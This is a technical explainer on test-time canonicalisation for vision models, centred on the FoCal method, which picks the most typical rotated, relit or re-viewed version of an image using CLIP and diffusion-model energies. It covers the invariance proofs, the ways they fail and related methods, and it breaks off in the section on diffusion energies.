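# Correcting images at test time: canonicalisation for vision models under rotation, viewpoint, lighting and day–night shifts

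## Why vision models fail on unusual views, and the idea of correcting the input

Test-time canonicalisation is a technique for making an existing vision model more reliable by changing the input image instead of retraining the model. A program generates several transformed versions of the image, scores how typical each one looks, and gives the most typical version to the model. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to photographs that are rotated, oddly lit or taken from a strange angle. Its method, FoCal (Foundation-model guided Canonicalization), is mainly meant to help two foundation models, CLIP and SAM. A foundation model is a large model, trained on very broad data, that other people reuse for many tasks.

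### CLIP, SAM and the photographs behind them

CLIP compares images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million image–text pairs from the internet and trained two networks together. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. For every batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. To classify a photograph, a user writes down some class names, such as "dog", "chair" and "bench", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. This is called "zero-shot" classification because it doesn't require training a classifier for those classes first.

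SAM, the Segment Anything Model, takes a prompt, such as a point on an object or a box around it, and returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. It does not name the object. Its training set holds over 11 million images and 1 billion masks, according to *Evaluating Large and Lightweight Vision Models for Irregular Component Segmentation* (2026). SAM 2 adds a memory to follow an object through a video. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) explains that SAM 3 works from concepts, so it depends on the meaning of what is in the picture as well as its shape.

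Photographs from the web are a skewed sample of the views a camera could capture. People mostly hold cameras upright and put the subject in the middle, as *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) observes; its model for detecting cropping also did better on sensible, upright photos. Singhal and colleagues call the surplus of upright poses and good lighting in training data "photographer's bias", and they blame it for part of the brittleness of CLIP and SAM. CLIP's training did little to offset the bias. Radford and colleagues used a random square crop as their only augmentation, so the training images showed sideways dogs about as often as photos posted online did.

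### One photograph, turned on its side

If $x$ is an upright photograph of a dog and the transformation $t$ turns it by 90 degrees, then $t(x)$ is the sideways picture. The orbit of $x$ is the set of all versions of it that a given group of transformations can produce. With quarter-turns, the orbit has four members.

A classifier $f$ is invariant to the turn if its output stays the same:

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

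It answers "dog" both times. A segmenter should not behave like this, because the dog's outline now lies on its side as well. What one wants from a segmenter is equivariance, where the output turns along with the input:

$$f(t(x)) = t'(f(x))$$

Here $t'$ is the matching transformation of the mask, in this case the same quarter-turn. The upright photograph is in-distribution for CLIP, meaning that it resembles CLIP's training images. The sideways one is out-of-distribution (OOD) to the extent that such images were rare in training. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) gives microscopy and aerial imagery as examples of fields where nobody can assume an upright pose.

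Several older methods aim to give the same answer for both pictures. Data augmentation adds turned or recoloured copies to the training set, so the network learns to treat them alike. An equivariant network has the symmetry built into its architecture, so its internal features turn when the image does. Test-time augmentation (TTA) leaves the trained model unchanged, runs it on several transformed copies of the input and averages the predictions.

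Canonicalisation also leaves the model unchanged, but it replaces the input with a single copy, the canonical view. This view need not be upright, since Singhal and colleagues require only that it be the same for all members of the orbit and in-distribution for the downstream model, the classifier or segmenter that receives it.

### How badly current models fail

Singhal and colleagues open with two examples. CLIP labels a chair seen from an unusual angle "bench", and SAM leaves body parts out of its mask when the subject lies sideways. These examples were chosen for a figure and don't show how often such errors happen.

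Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured the problem in an earlier generation of models. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, upright and in odd poses, and asked people and networks to choose between two labels. Four of five vision networks made no mistakes on the upright objects. On the odd poses, the best of the five scored 70.1%, where guessing gives 50%, while people with unlimited time scored 98.9%. The comparison is a little unfair to the networks, since a network's own errors guided the choice of nearly half of the odd poses, but the best network scored only 82% on the others. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), scored 97.7%, so the weakness was not universal even then.

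*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) reports an experiment in which CLIP was shown a toy elephant, a toy giraffe and a toy stegosaurus on a turntable. As the toys turned, CLIP's similarity scores for ten text descriptions shifted by a statistically significant amount, and the correct class scored highest on average when the animal stood side-on. Three toys are too few to tell us much about the size of the effect in general, but they show that the score depends on the view, which a search for a better view requires.

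Failures are milder in segmentation under a moving camera. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven image encoders, without further training, on frames of real objects in 15 classes. The frames were grouped by how far the camera had moved from its first position, in 15-degree steps up to 90 degrees. Each encoder turned patches of some reference frames into features, which were stored with their correct labels. Each patch of a new view then took its label from the 30 most similar stored patches. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true masks overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

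CLIP's score fell modestly, from 0.755 with reference views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees to 0.701 with a single reference at 0 degrees. DINOv3, a recent Meta encoder trained on images without labels, scored highest in both settings, falling from 0.809 to 0.773. TIPS, an encoder trained on image–text pairs, fell from 0.667 to 0.462 and was the only one to lose more than a tenth of its relative score within one 15-degree step. This evidence is limited because the test moved the camera around the object without rotating the picture in its own plane, did not require the encoders to name anything, and did not include SAM.

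Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) report the sharpest recent failures in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*. They tested six vision-language models on pairs of images in which the second was a rotated copy of either the first or a different image. The model had to answer whether rotating the first image could give the second, so guessing would score 50%. The images were photographs and sketches from seven object categories, rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, rotated by 10 to 90 degrees.

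| Model | Rotation question, photos | Rotation question, sketches | Rotation question, characters | Naming the object, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 92.3% | 75.6% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.7% | 57.3% | 54.2% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.6% | 52.8% | 56.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4% | 52.3% | 50.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3% | 50.4% | 51.0% | 96.5% |

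The weaker models mostly answered "no" regardless of the pair. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected every false pair of photographs but accepted only 0.5% of the true ones, for an average accuracy of about 50%, no better than chance. These models failed at judging geometry, and the table doesn't show that rotation stops them from recognising things. They named the object almost without error (last column), although each pair included the unrotated original, so a model could answer from that image alone. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) separates the two abilities more clearly. Many models could read text directly from the original or the rotated image, yet scored near zero when they had to predict from the original what the rotated version would read.

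A smaller measurement by Qiu and colleagues, on the image encoders alone, is more relevant to canonicalisation. They compared the embedding of a character with that of its rotated copy in CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In all four, similarity stayed high up to about 30 degrees and dropped at larger angles. CLIP classifies an image only by comparing this embedding with the class names, so a change in the embedding can change the label.

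*RotBench* (2025) suggests that asking a model how an image is rotated, then turning it back, would often fail. Given four possible rotations, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified every upright image correctly, but only 72% of those at 180 degrees, 44% at 270 and 30% at 90. CLIP and related models also struggle to name the viewpoint. In *V-CAPE* (2026), a study of edited product images, they told left, right and front views apart with 33–47% accuracy and were heavily biased towards "front". A method that needs the model to state the pose in words therefore relies on a weak ability, although the encoders may still contain the information, since *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) rejects the hypothesis that they fail to preserve it.

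Comparable figures for SAM 2 or SAM 3 on sideways or dark photographs are hard to find. *Evaluating Large and Lightweight Vision Models for Irregular Component Segmentation* makes only the more general point that low contrast and unusual shapes can degrade SAM's masks. The case for correcting the input therefore looks strongest for encoders like CLIP that people use unmodified, and weaker for the best vision-language models, some of which already handle unusual poses.

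### From mental rotation to a search at test time

The idea of correcting the input comes from psychology. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two pictures of an unfamiliar block figure, one of them rotated and possibly mirrored, and asked whether both showed the same object. People took longer as the angle between the figures grew, as if they were turning one in their heads, which psychologists call mental rotation. Pierre Jolicoeur found a similar pattern for everyday objects in 1985. Recognition time rises linearly with the angle from upright, as *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) recounts. Tarr and Pinker linked mental rotation to object recognition in 1989.

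The experiment by Ollikka and colleagues fits this account. When they flashed the images for 40 or 150 milliseconds and then covered them with noise, people's accuracy on odd poses fell close to that of the networks. Extra viewing time evidently helps, but it is unclear whether people use it for mental rotation, and even those given little time made different mistakes from the networks. The analogy is therefore more useful as inspiration than as an explanation.

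Image encoders capture some of the information needed for mental rotation. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal features of CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a supervised network to tell rotated objects from mirrored ones. The middle layers often contained the necessary information about pose, but much of it was lost by the last layer. Only the largest DINOv3 had any success with freely rotated block figures.

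Engineers first built the correction into the network. The spatial transformer network of Jaderberg and colleagues (2015) contains a module that learns to predict a transformation and apply it, so that the remaining layers receive a straightened signal. Rotating a sideways photograph back recovers the original, but *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (2020) proves that rotating a convolutional network's internal feature maps does not in general have the same effect, even if the input's pose is known perfectly. This is a good reason to correct the image itself rather than the feature maps.

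Spatial transformers also need transformed examples to train on. Kaba and colleagues (2022) generalised the idea with learned canonicalisation, in which a trained function gives each version of the input a number called an energy. The energy should be low for the preferred version, and the system picks the version with the lowest energy. PRLC, by Mondal and colleagues (2023), added a term that pulls the chosen view towards the poses in the training set. Both methods still require training for each dataset and each kind of transformation.

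Schmidt and Stober (2024), in *Tilt your Head*, dropped that training. Their method searches through rotations, scalings and shears of the input in a tree, with one type of transformation per level, and uses an already trained classifier's output scores to choose the version that looks most familiar. Raw confidence was a poor guide because on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, it rose when images were turned by 90 degrees and when the search shrank an image until it almost vanished. Schmidt and Stober therefore averaged the score over several noisy runs, smoothed it across neighbouring transformations and used its curvature instead of its value.

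FoCal still searches over transformed versions of the image, but it scores them with foundation models instead of the downstream classifier. These models were trained on enough photographs to measure how ordinary an image looks. FoCal also extends the range of transformations to lighting and three-dimensional viewpoint. Singhal and colleagues describe the method as two steps, vary and rank.

Varying the image produces the candidates. For the sideways dog, the program makes eight copies, each turned 45 degrees further than the last. For a chair seen from below, a generative model builds a three-dimensional version and renders it from other directions. For a colour cast, the program shifts the tint.

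The method ranks the candidates by an energy that combines two scores. CLIP scores how well each candidate matches something on a list of class names. Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures, scores how ordinary the candidate looks. The candidate with the lowest combined energy becomes the canonical view, and the unchanged downstream model runs on it. If that model is a segmenter, its mask must then be rotated back by the same angle to fit the original photograph.

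## Why picking the lowest-energy version gives a stable answer

A canonicaliser must settle on the same version of the dog whichever of the four quarter-turned pictures it receives. Choosing the version with the lowest energy achieves this. For a set $T$ of transformations, the rule is

$$h(x) = \arg\min_{t \in T} E(t(x))$$

where $E$ is the energy, $h(x)$ is the chosen transformation, and $h(x)(x)$, the image that results from applying it to $x$, is the canonical view. Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022) proved in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions* that the rule gives stable answers, and Singhal and colleagues rely on their proof for FoCal.

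### The proof

The proof requires $T$ to be a group. In a group, one member does nothing, applying any two members in a row has the same effect as applying a single member, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Quarter-turns form a group. For example, two turns of 270 degrees make a turn of 180, and a turn of 90 undoes a turn of 270.

Suppose that some member $s$ of the group has turned the photograph $x$ into $s(x)$. The candidates for $s(x)$ are the images $t(s(x))$. Each of them is also a candidate for $x$, because $s$ followed by $t$ is a member of $T$. Conversely, the search can reach any candidate $u(x)$ of the original from $s(x)$ by undoing $s$ and then applying $u$, which again amounts to a single member of $T$. So the photograph and its transformed copy have the same orbit:

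$$\{t(s(x)) : t \in T\} = \{u(x) : u \in T\}$$

Both searches compare the same images with the same energies. If a single image has the lowest energy, both end on it:

$$h(s(x))(s(x)) = h(x)(x)$$

Any classifier $f$ then gives both photographs the same label, whatever $E$ measures. Even if $E$ were the brightness of the top-left pixel, all four dogs would get the same label as long as only one version had the darkest top-left pixel.

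A segmenter needs one more step, because its mask has to fit the photograph it was given. To reach the canonical view from $s(x)$, the program has to undo $s$ first, so $h(s(x)) = h(x)\,s^{-1}$. After running the segmenter on the canonical view, the program applies the inverse of the chosen transformation to the mask:

$$F(x) = \left(h(x)'\right)^{-1} f\big(h(x)(x)\big)$$

The prime marks the matching transformation of the mask, as before. If $s(x)$ replaces $x$, the segmenter receives the same canonical view and produces the same mask. The inverse of $h(x)\,s^{-1}$ is $s\,h(x)^{-1}$, so the mask gets the same correction as for $x$, followed by $s'$. Therefore $F(s(x)) = s'(F(x))$, which means $F$ is equivariant.

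### Four rotations worked through

Suppose the picture of the dog has an energy of 1.0 when upright, 3.2 when rotated 90 degrees clockwise, 2.1 when upside down and 3.0 when rotated 270 degrees clockwise. The candidates' energies for each input picture are then as follows.

| Picture received | No turn | Turn by 90° | Turn by 180° | Turn by 270° | Chosen turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | none |
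| Turned by 90° | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 270° |
| Upside down | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 180° |
| Turned by 270° | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 90° |

Every row holds the same four numbers in a shifted order, so the program always picks the version with energy 1.0 and the classifier always receives the upright dog. If the downstream model is SAM and the dog arrives turned by 90 degrees, the program turns it by another 270 degrees and SAM outlines the upright dog. The program then turns the outline back by 270 degrees to match the original image.

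If the energy of the upside-down version were lowered to 0.9, that version would be selected in all four rows, and the answer would be as invariant as before. But if the classifier mistakes upside-down dogs for bats, it would now answer "bat" in all four cases, even for the upright photograph, which it would have classified correctly without canonicalisation.

### When the stable answer is also correct

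For accuracy, Singhal and colleagues therefore add three assumptions: at least one candidate is in-distribution, in-distribution images have lower energy than out-of-distribution ones, and the downstream model works best on in-distribution images. If the orbit contains an in-distribution image and that image has the lowest energy, the search will find it, but the model may still mislabel it.

All three assumptions can fail. A search over rotations alone cannot find a normal version of a photograph that is both sideways and badly underexposed. The energy can also favour a view that looks typical but is wrong. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* makes this point about classes whose pose is ambiguous. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a typical 9. If one is an exact rotation of the other, every rotation-invariant classifier has to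 give them the same label, however good its energy function is.

A view that is typical of web photographs may not be typical of the images on which a specialised downstream classifier was trained. PRLC avoids this problem by training on the target dataset, whereas FoCal relies on the two image distributions being similar. For some images, no view is more typical than another. Kaba and colleagues mention certain astronomical and biological images, which lack content that identifies a meaningful orientation.

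Kaba and colleagues also measured how much consistency alone helps, using randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 4.90%. Adding an untrained canonicaliser, whose random weights pick a consistent but arbitrary rotation, reduced this to 3.91%, and a trained canonicaliser that chose among quarter-turns reduced it to 2.41%. The arbitrary rotation helped only because the classifier was trained on the canonicalised digits and could adapt to whatever view it received. FoCal's downstream model isn't trained on canonicalised images, so the view has to be one it already handles well.

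### What breaks the guarantee

The theorem of Kaba and colleagues has two conditions. First, when the input turns, the scores of the candidate transformations must shift with it, as they do in the table above. This always holds if each score is the energy of the resulting image. Second, the lowest-energy transformation must be unique, except where the image's symmetry makes several transformations produce the same image. Kaba and colleagues don't prove that neural networks meet the second condition, but they conjecture that, under weak assumptions, suitable networks do so almost surely.

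Ties for the lowest energy can break invariance. Suppose the upright and upside-down dogs both score 1.0 and the program breaks the tie by, for example, taking the first winner on its list. It then leaves an upright dog upright and an upside-down dog upside down. Exact ties between long decimal numbers are rare, but near-ties can have the same effect when the energy is an estimate. FoCal's diffusion energy is an average over random noise, so two runs with different noise may rank two close candidates differently. With a finite group, every orbit has at least one minimum, and *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (2024) can handle exact ties by keeping all the minimisers as a weighted set and averaging the model's outputs over them. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization* allows for an energy with several unrelated minimisers, gives up the formal guarantee and checks the results by experiment.

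**Symmetric objects.** A playing card looks the same after a half-turn, so two different turns always lead to the same canonical view. This is harmless for a classifier, which receives the same image either way. For a segmenter, however, the two turns map the mask back differently. If the segmenter marks only the upper of the card's two figures, the final mask may land on either one. Strict equivariance is impossible here because the half-turned card is the same input as the original, so a program cannot give it a different turn. Kaba and colleagues therefore prove a relaxed version, in which the output is correct up to a symmetry of the input. As in the proof above, turning the input turns the whole set of lowest-energy transformations with it. Members of that set differ only by a symmetry, so the possible outputs do too. Kaba and colleagues regard the relaxation as an advantage because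 it allows a model to give an asymmetric output for a symmetric input.

**Cropped corners.** Turning a square photograph by 45 degrees pushes its corners out of the frame, and no choice of energy can restore them when the photograph is turned back. Singhal and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy with an oracle, a system that is told the true rotation and undoes it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a ResNet-50 classifier scored 73.3% on upright images and 70.8% on images that had been rotated by a random multiple of 45 degrees and then corrected by the oracle. CLIP fell from 77.1% to 75.3%. Half of these rotations are multiples of 90 degrees, which cut nothing off a square image, so the loss at the diagonal angles was probably about twice the average, or 5 points for ResNet-50 and 3.6 for CLIP.

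**Angles between grid points.** With eight candidates spaced 45 degrees apart, a photograph tilted by 20 degrees has versions at 20, 65, 110 degrees and so on, but none at zero, so its orbit shares no image with that of the upright photograph. The closest version is never more than 22.5 degrees from upright, which may be close enough, since Qiu and colleagues found that image embeddings changed little up to about 30 degrees. Some damage also occurs at the grid points, because a 45-degree turn requires interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels to fill the new grid. Two such turns therefore give a slightly blurrier picture than one 90-degree turn.

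**Approximate search.** The theorem assumes that the program finds the true minimum. It can do this for eight rotations by trying them all, but not for a continuous range of angles, scales and tints. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization* notes that the energy generally has several valleys as the transformation varies, so a search may stop in the wrong one and return an out-of-distribution image. Searches from two copies of the same photograph may also start in different valleys. In the digit experiment by Kaba and colleagues, a canonicaliser that minimised an energy by following its slope had an error rate of 3.35%, compared with 2.41% for the network that compared four rotations directly. They found that the search could get stuck in flat regions.

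**Transformations that cannot be undone.** A photograph of the back of a car does not show the front. A generative model can invent a plausible front, but a search that starts from a photograph of the real front will compare different candidates. Singhal and colleagues accept that the guarantee covers only invertible transformations, which excludes changes of viewpoint. They claim approximate invariance in some easier cases, but this has to be tested by experiment.

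Lighting corrections can fail to form a group when their range is bounded. Gamma correction, for example, brightens or darkens a picture by raising every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to some power. An exponent of 2 darkens a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.25, and an exponent of 0.5 lightens it to 0.71. Applying two corrections in a row multiplies their exponents, so the set of all positive exponents is a group. The exponents between 0.5 and 2 do not form a group, because applying 2 twice gives 4, which is outside that range.

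Suppose the energy is lowest for the photograph as taken, with exponent 1, and rises steadily as the picture gets lighter or darker. A search over corrections from 0.5 to 2 then gives these results:

| Exponent of the picture received | Exponents within reach | Exponent of the canonical view | Final value of the mid-grey pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
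| 2 | 1 to 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 to 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

One photograph has led to three canonical views, even though the search was exact and the energy was perfect. The answer is stable only when the search interval is wide enough to undo the distortion. A wider interval can undo larger distortions, but it still has a limit, and it gives the search more chances to find a strange image that happens to have low energy.

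### Small changes that switch the view

The guarantee covers transformed copies of one photograph, but not photographs that differ slightly in some other way, such as consecutive frames of a video. Suppose the upright dog has an energy of 1.00 and the upside-down dog 1.01. A little camera noise could raise the upright energy to 1.02, and the canonical view would flip by 180 degrees. This is less likely when the gap between the two lowest energies is larger. In the first example above, the gap was 1.1, so a disturbance would have to change some energy by at least 0.55 to change which version is chosen.

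A better energy function cannot remove these jumps entirely. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that canonicalisation keeps every continuous model continuous only if the canonical view changes continuously with the input, and that for many groups no such view exists. Their simplest case is the number line, where the allowed transformations are shifts by whole numbers. A canonicaliser must send $x$ to $x$ plus some whole number. If its output changes continuously, that whole number cannot jump, so it is the same for every $x$ and the outputs for 0 and 1 differ by 1. But 0 and 1 are in the same orbit and should have the same output.

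Something similar happens with photographs. If a picture of a dog gradually fades into a copy of itself rotated by a quarter-turn, the chosen turn must jump somewhere along the way. The dog ends up on its side, so invariance requires a different turn at the end than at the start, and a choice among four turns cannot change gradually. This is a special case of a theorem by Dym and colleagues on finite groups. The theorem implies that, among methods that average a model's output equally over some set of quarter-turns, only averaging over all four keeps the output continuous for every continuous model.

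Dym and colleagues also prove that continuous canonicalisation is impossible for rotations of point clouds (objects represented as lists of coordinates) with at least as many points as dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, a natural rule is to rotate the cloud until its first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. If that point is close to the centre, moving it slightly to the other side turns the whole cloud by 180 degrees. They report such jumps in a trained point-cloud canonicaliser too.

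Their remedy for discontinuity is to average over several views, with unequal weights that fade to zero as a view becomes ill-defined. They tested this on handwritten digits turned into 100 points in random order, so the canonicaliser had to undo the ordering. Sorting the points from left to right, which is discontinuous, gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 25.5% for the same kind of network with no correction. The better of two weighted schemes reached 88.7% with 25 runs of the network per digit, but only 74.2% with a single run. Discontinuity lowered accuracy by about three points in this test, far less than having no canonicaliser did, though a result on orderings may not carry over to rotated photographs.

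Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, raise the same objection to canonicalisation in general and list FoCal among the methods that search for a view at test time. They argue that jumps make training less stable and harm generalisation. FoCal trains nothing, so the concern about training does not apply to it, but it can still switch between versions at test time.

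Their solution is to let every class choose its own view. To judge whether a picture shows a horse, the network looks for the rotation that looks most like a horse, then does the same for dogs and cats. The score of class $j$ is

$$S_j(x) = \max_{t \in T} f_j(t(x))$$

where $f_j$ is the network's output for that class, and the class with the highest score wins. The best view may still switch suddenly, but the score does not. If a small change to the picture alters $f_j$ by less than some amount at every rotation, it alters the maximum by less than that amount as well. The same reasoning applies to small changes in the network, and Lin and Levie use it to prove that such a system can approximate any continuous function that respects the symmetry.

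This remedy suits classification better than segmentation, where a sudden change of view can still alter the output mask. It also gives each wrong class its highest score across all the views. If an upside-down dog looks like a bat, the bat score will be high for every dog. Lin and Levie can limit this because they train the network with the search in place, so it learns to keep the bat score low for dogs in any position. CLIP was not trained this way, and Schmidt and Stober found that an ordinary classifier's raw confidence could rise when an image was turned the wrong way. Lin and Levie's gains over standard canonicalisation are on molecules, proteins and point clouds, so it is still unclear whether the method would help an unmodified CLIP on photographs.

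### Weighing the views by probability

Kim, Kaba and colleagues, whose method is called TIED (Transformation-Inverting Energy Diffusion), replace the single winner with a probability for every transformation. In *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026), they treat the received picture $\tilde{x}$ as the result of applying an unknown transformation $g$ to a normal picture. If all transformations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each $g$ once the picture is known:

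$$p(g \mid \tilde{x}) \propto p_{\text{data}}\big(g^{-1}\tilde{x}\big)\,\big|\det J_{g^{-1}}(\tilde{x})\big|$$

The first factor measures how common the restored image $g^{-1}\tilde{x}$ is among normal images. It equals $e^{-E(g^{-1}\tilde{x})}$ when the energy is the negative log of the probability. The second factor, the Jacobian term, measures how much undoing $g$ stretches or shrinks volume in image space.

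Quarter-turns only move pixels, so their Jacobian term is 1. The energies 1.0, 3.2, 2.1 and 3.0 then give the upright dog a probability of 63% and the upside-down dog 21%. Lowering the upside-down dog's energy to 0.9 changes the probabilities to 43% and 47%. They change gradually as the energy falls, whereas the hard rule would switch from the upright dog to the upside-down one as the energy passed 1.0.

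The Jacobian term matters for contrast. If undoing $g$ halves each of an image's $n$ pixel values, the term is $(1/2)^n$, which makes that candidate much less probable. This is because doubling contrast spreads the same pictures over a much larger volume, so any particular result is less likely. FoCal's rule doesn't include this term. That makes no difference for quarter-turns, but for contrast the lowest-energy image may not be the most probable correction, even if the energy is a perfect negative log-probability.

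The posterior is equivariant for any energy function. If a further transformation $k$ acts on the picture, then $kg$ takes over the role of $g$, and the restored picture stays the same:

$$(kg)^{-1}(k\tilde{x}) = g^{-1}k^{-1}k\tilde{x} = g^{-1}\tilde{x}$$

The energy therefore stays the same. The Jacobian term gains a factor that is identical for every $g$, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. A model that draws $g$ from the posterior, runs on the restored picture and maps the result back is equivariant on average, although single draws may differ. Kim and colleagues can average over many draws, but in practice they keep the one with the lowest energy, which brings back some of the abrupt changes that come from choosing a single transformation. Their proof assumes that every transformation except the identity changes the picture. This excludes symmetric objects,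 but they argue that it doesn't limit the method in practice.

The scaling also means the energy only has to rank the versions of a single image correctly, which is much easier than estimating how probable any image is. Adding 100 to the energy of every version of one photograph changes neither the posterior nor the version FoCal picks. A cluttered street may score far worse than a dog on a lawn without affecting the result for either, because the two are never compared. FoCal's assumption that in-distribution images have lower energy than OOD ones is therefore stronger than it needs to be, as long as the program compares candidates only with each other and not with a fixed threshold.

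## How CLIP and diffusion models score how typical an image looks

Any energy gives a stable answer, but accuracy depends on the energy used. Singhal and colleagues describe FoCal as choosing the version of the image with the highest likelihood under CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Neither model's score is strictly a likelihood, though both are related to one.

### The energy of a classifier

A classifier gives an image $x$ one number per class, called a logit. If $f(x)[c]$ is the logit of class $c$, the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

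$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)[c]}}{\sum_k e^{f(x)[k]}}$$

Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), whom Singhal and colleagues follow, used the same logits to define a joint probability of the image and its class:

$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{f(x)[c]}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes all the probabilities add up to one. Summing over the classes gives the probability of the image alone, and dividing the joint probability by this sum gives back the softmax, so the two definitions agree. The negative log of the image's probability, without the constant $\log Z$, is the energy:

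$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f(x)[c]}$$

The energy is low when at least one logit is high. Ordinary classifier training does not determine the energy, because adding 10 to every logit of one image lowers its energy by 10 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Two classifiers could therefore give the same probabilities for every image but differ in which images they score as common.

FoCal replaces this log-sum-exp formula with a simpler one:

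$$E_{\text{CLIP}}(x) = \alpha \cdot \operatorname{mean}_c f(x)[c] - \beta \cdot \max_c f(x)[c]$$

The logits are the cosine similarities between the image and the class names in a large version of CLIP. In most tests $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. FoCal's energy behaves differently from the log-sum-exp energy, although Singhal and colleagues present it as a simplification. If every similarity rises by the same amount, the log-sum-exp energy falls by that amount, while FoCal's energy rises by half of it. FoCal's energy is low when the image is much more similar to one class name than to the others.

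The following example uses five classes and invented similarities for three pictures.

| Picture | Dog | Horse | Bench | Chair | Car | Mean | Maximum | Log-sum-exp energy | FoCal's CLIP energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −1.792 | 0.030 |
| Sideways dog | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 | −1.800 | 0.070 |
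| Plain grey | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.659 | 0.025 |

The log-sum-exp energy gives the sideways dog a slightly better score than the upright one. Cosine similarities are so small that the formula depends mainly on their average, which is highest for the sideways dog. Multiplying them by 100 first would make the largest one dominate, and the upright dog would then score clearly better, at −30.0 against −24.0. FoCal's formula ranks the upright dog above the sideways one without rescaling, because the upright dog's best match is stronger and its average similarity is lower.

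However, FoCal's formula gives the plain grey picture the lowest energy, because whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the energy falls if all the similarities fall together. This does little harm in a search over rotations, since rotating a picture doesn't remove its content. A search over contrast or camera positions could include nearly empty pictures, and the outcome would depend on how low CLIP's similarities for them are.

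The CLIP term also needs a list of classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a change in one similarity barely moves the mean, so the mean acts as a baseline for the best match. With a single class, the mean and the maximum are equal, and the energy reduces to $(\alpha - \beta)$ times the similarity. Singhal and colleagues used the single class "street" in their day–night test because it was unclear which classes would suit it. Under the usual weights, the picture that looks least like a street would have the lowest energy, so the test makes sense only if $\beta$ was larger than $\alpha$. Singhal and colleagues do not list separate weights for this test.

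A CLIP classifier already has a list of class names, but a segmenter such as SAM does not, so someone has to choose a list for it. If the object is missing from the list, the search finds the view that most resembles something else on it. For example, a dog scored against the names of furniture might end up in the position that looks most like a bench. Even with a complete list, the energy favours a view in which one class stands out, even if that class is wrong.

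FoCal is related to Lin and Levie's method, which picks the best view separately for each class. If $\alpha$ is zero and the downstream model is the same CLIP model that does the scoring, FoCal picks the view with the highest similarity to any single class. Lin and Levie's rule picks the class with that same highest similarity, so both methods give the same label. With $\alpha$ at 1 the labels can differ, but FoCal's experiments with CLIP alone are still a rough test of Lin and Levie's rule on a model that wasn't trained for it.

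### The error in predicting noise

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and adjusting the network until it predicts that noise well. FoCal adds noise to each candidate in the same way and measures the error of the prediction:

$$E_{\text{diff}}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2\Big], \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

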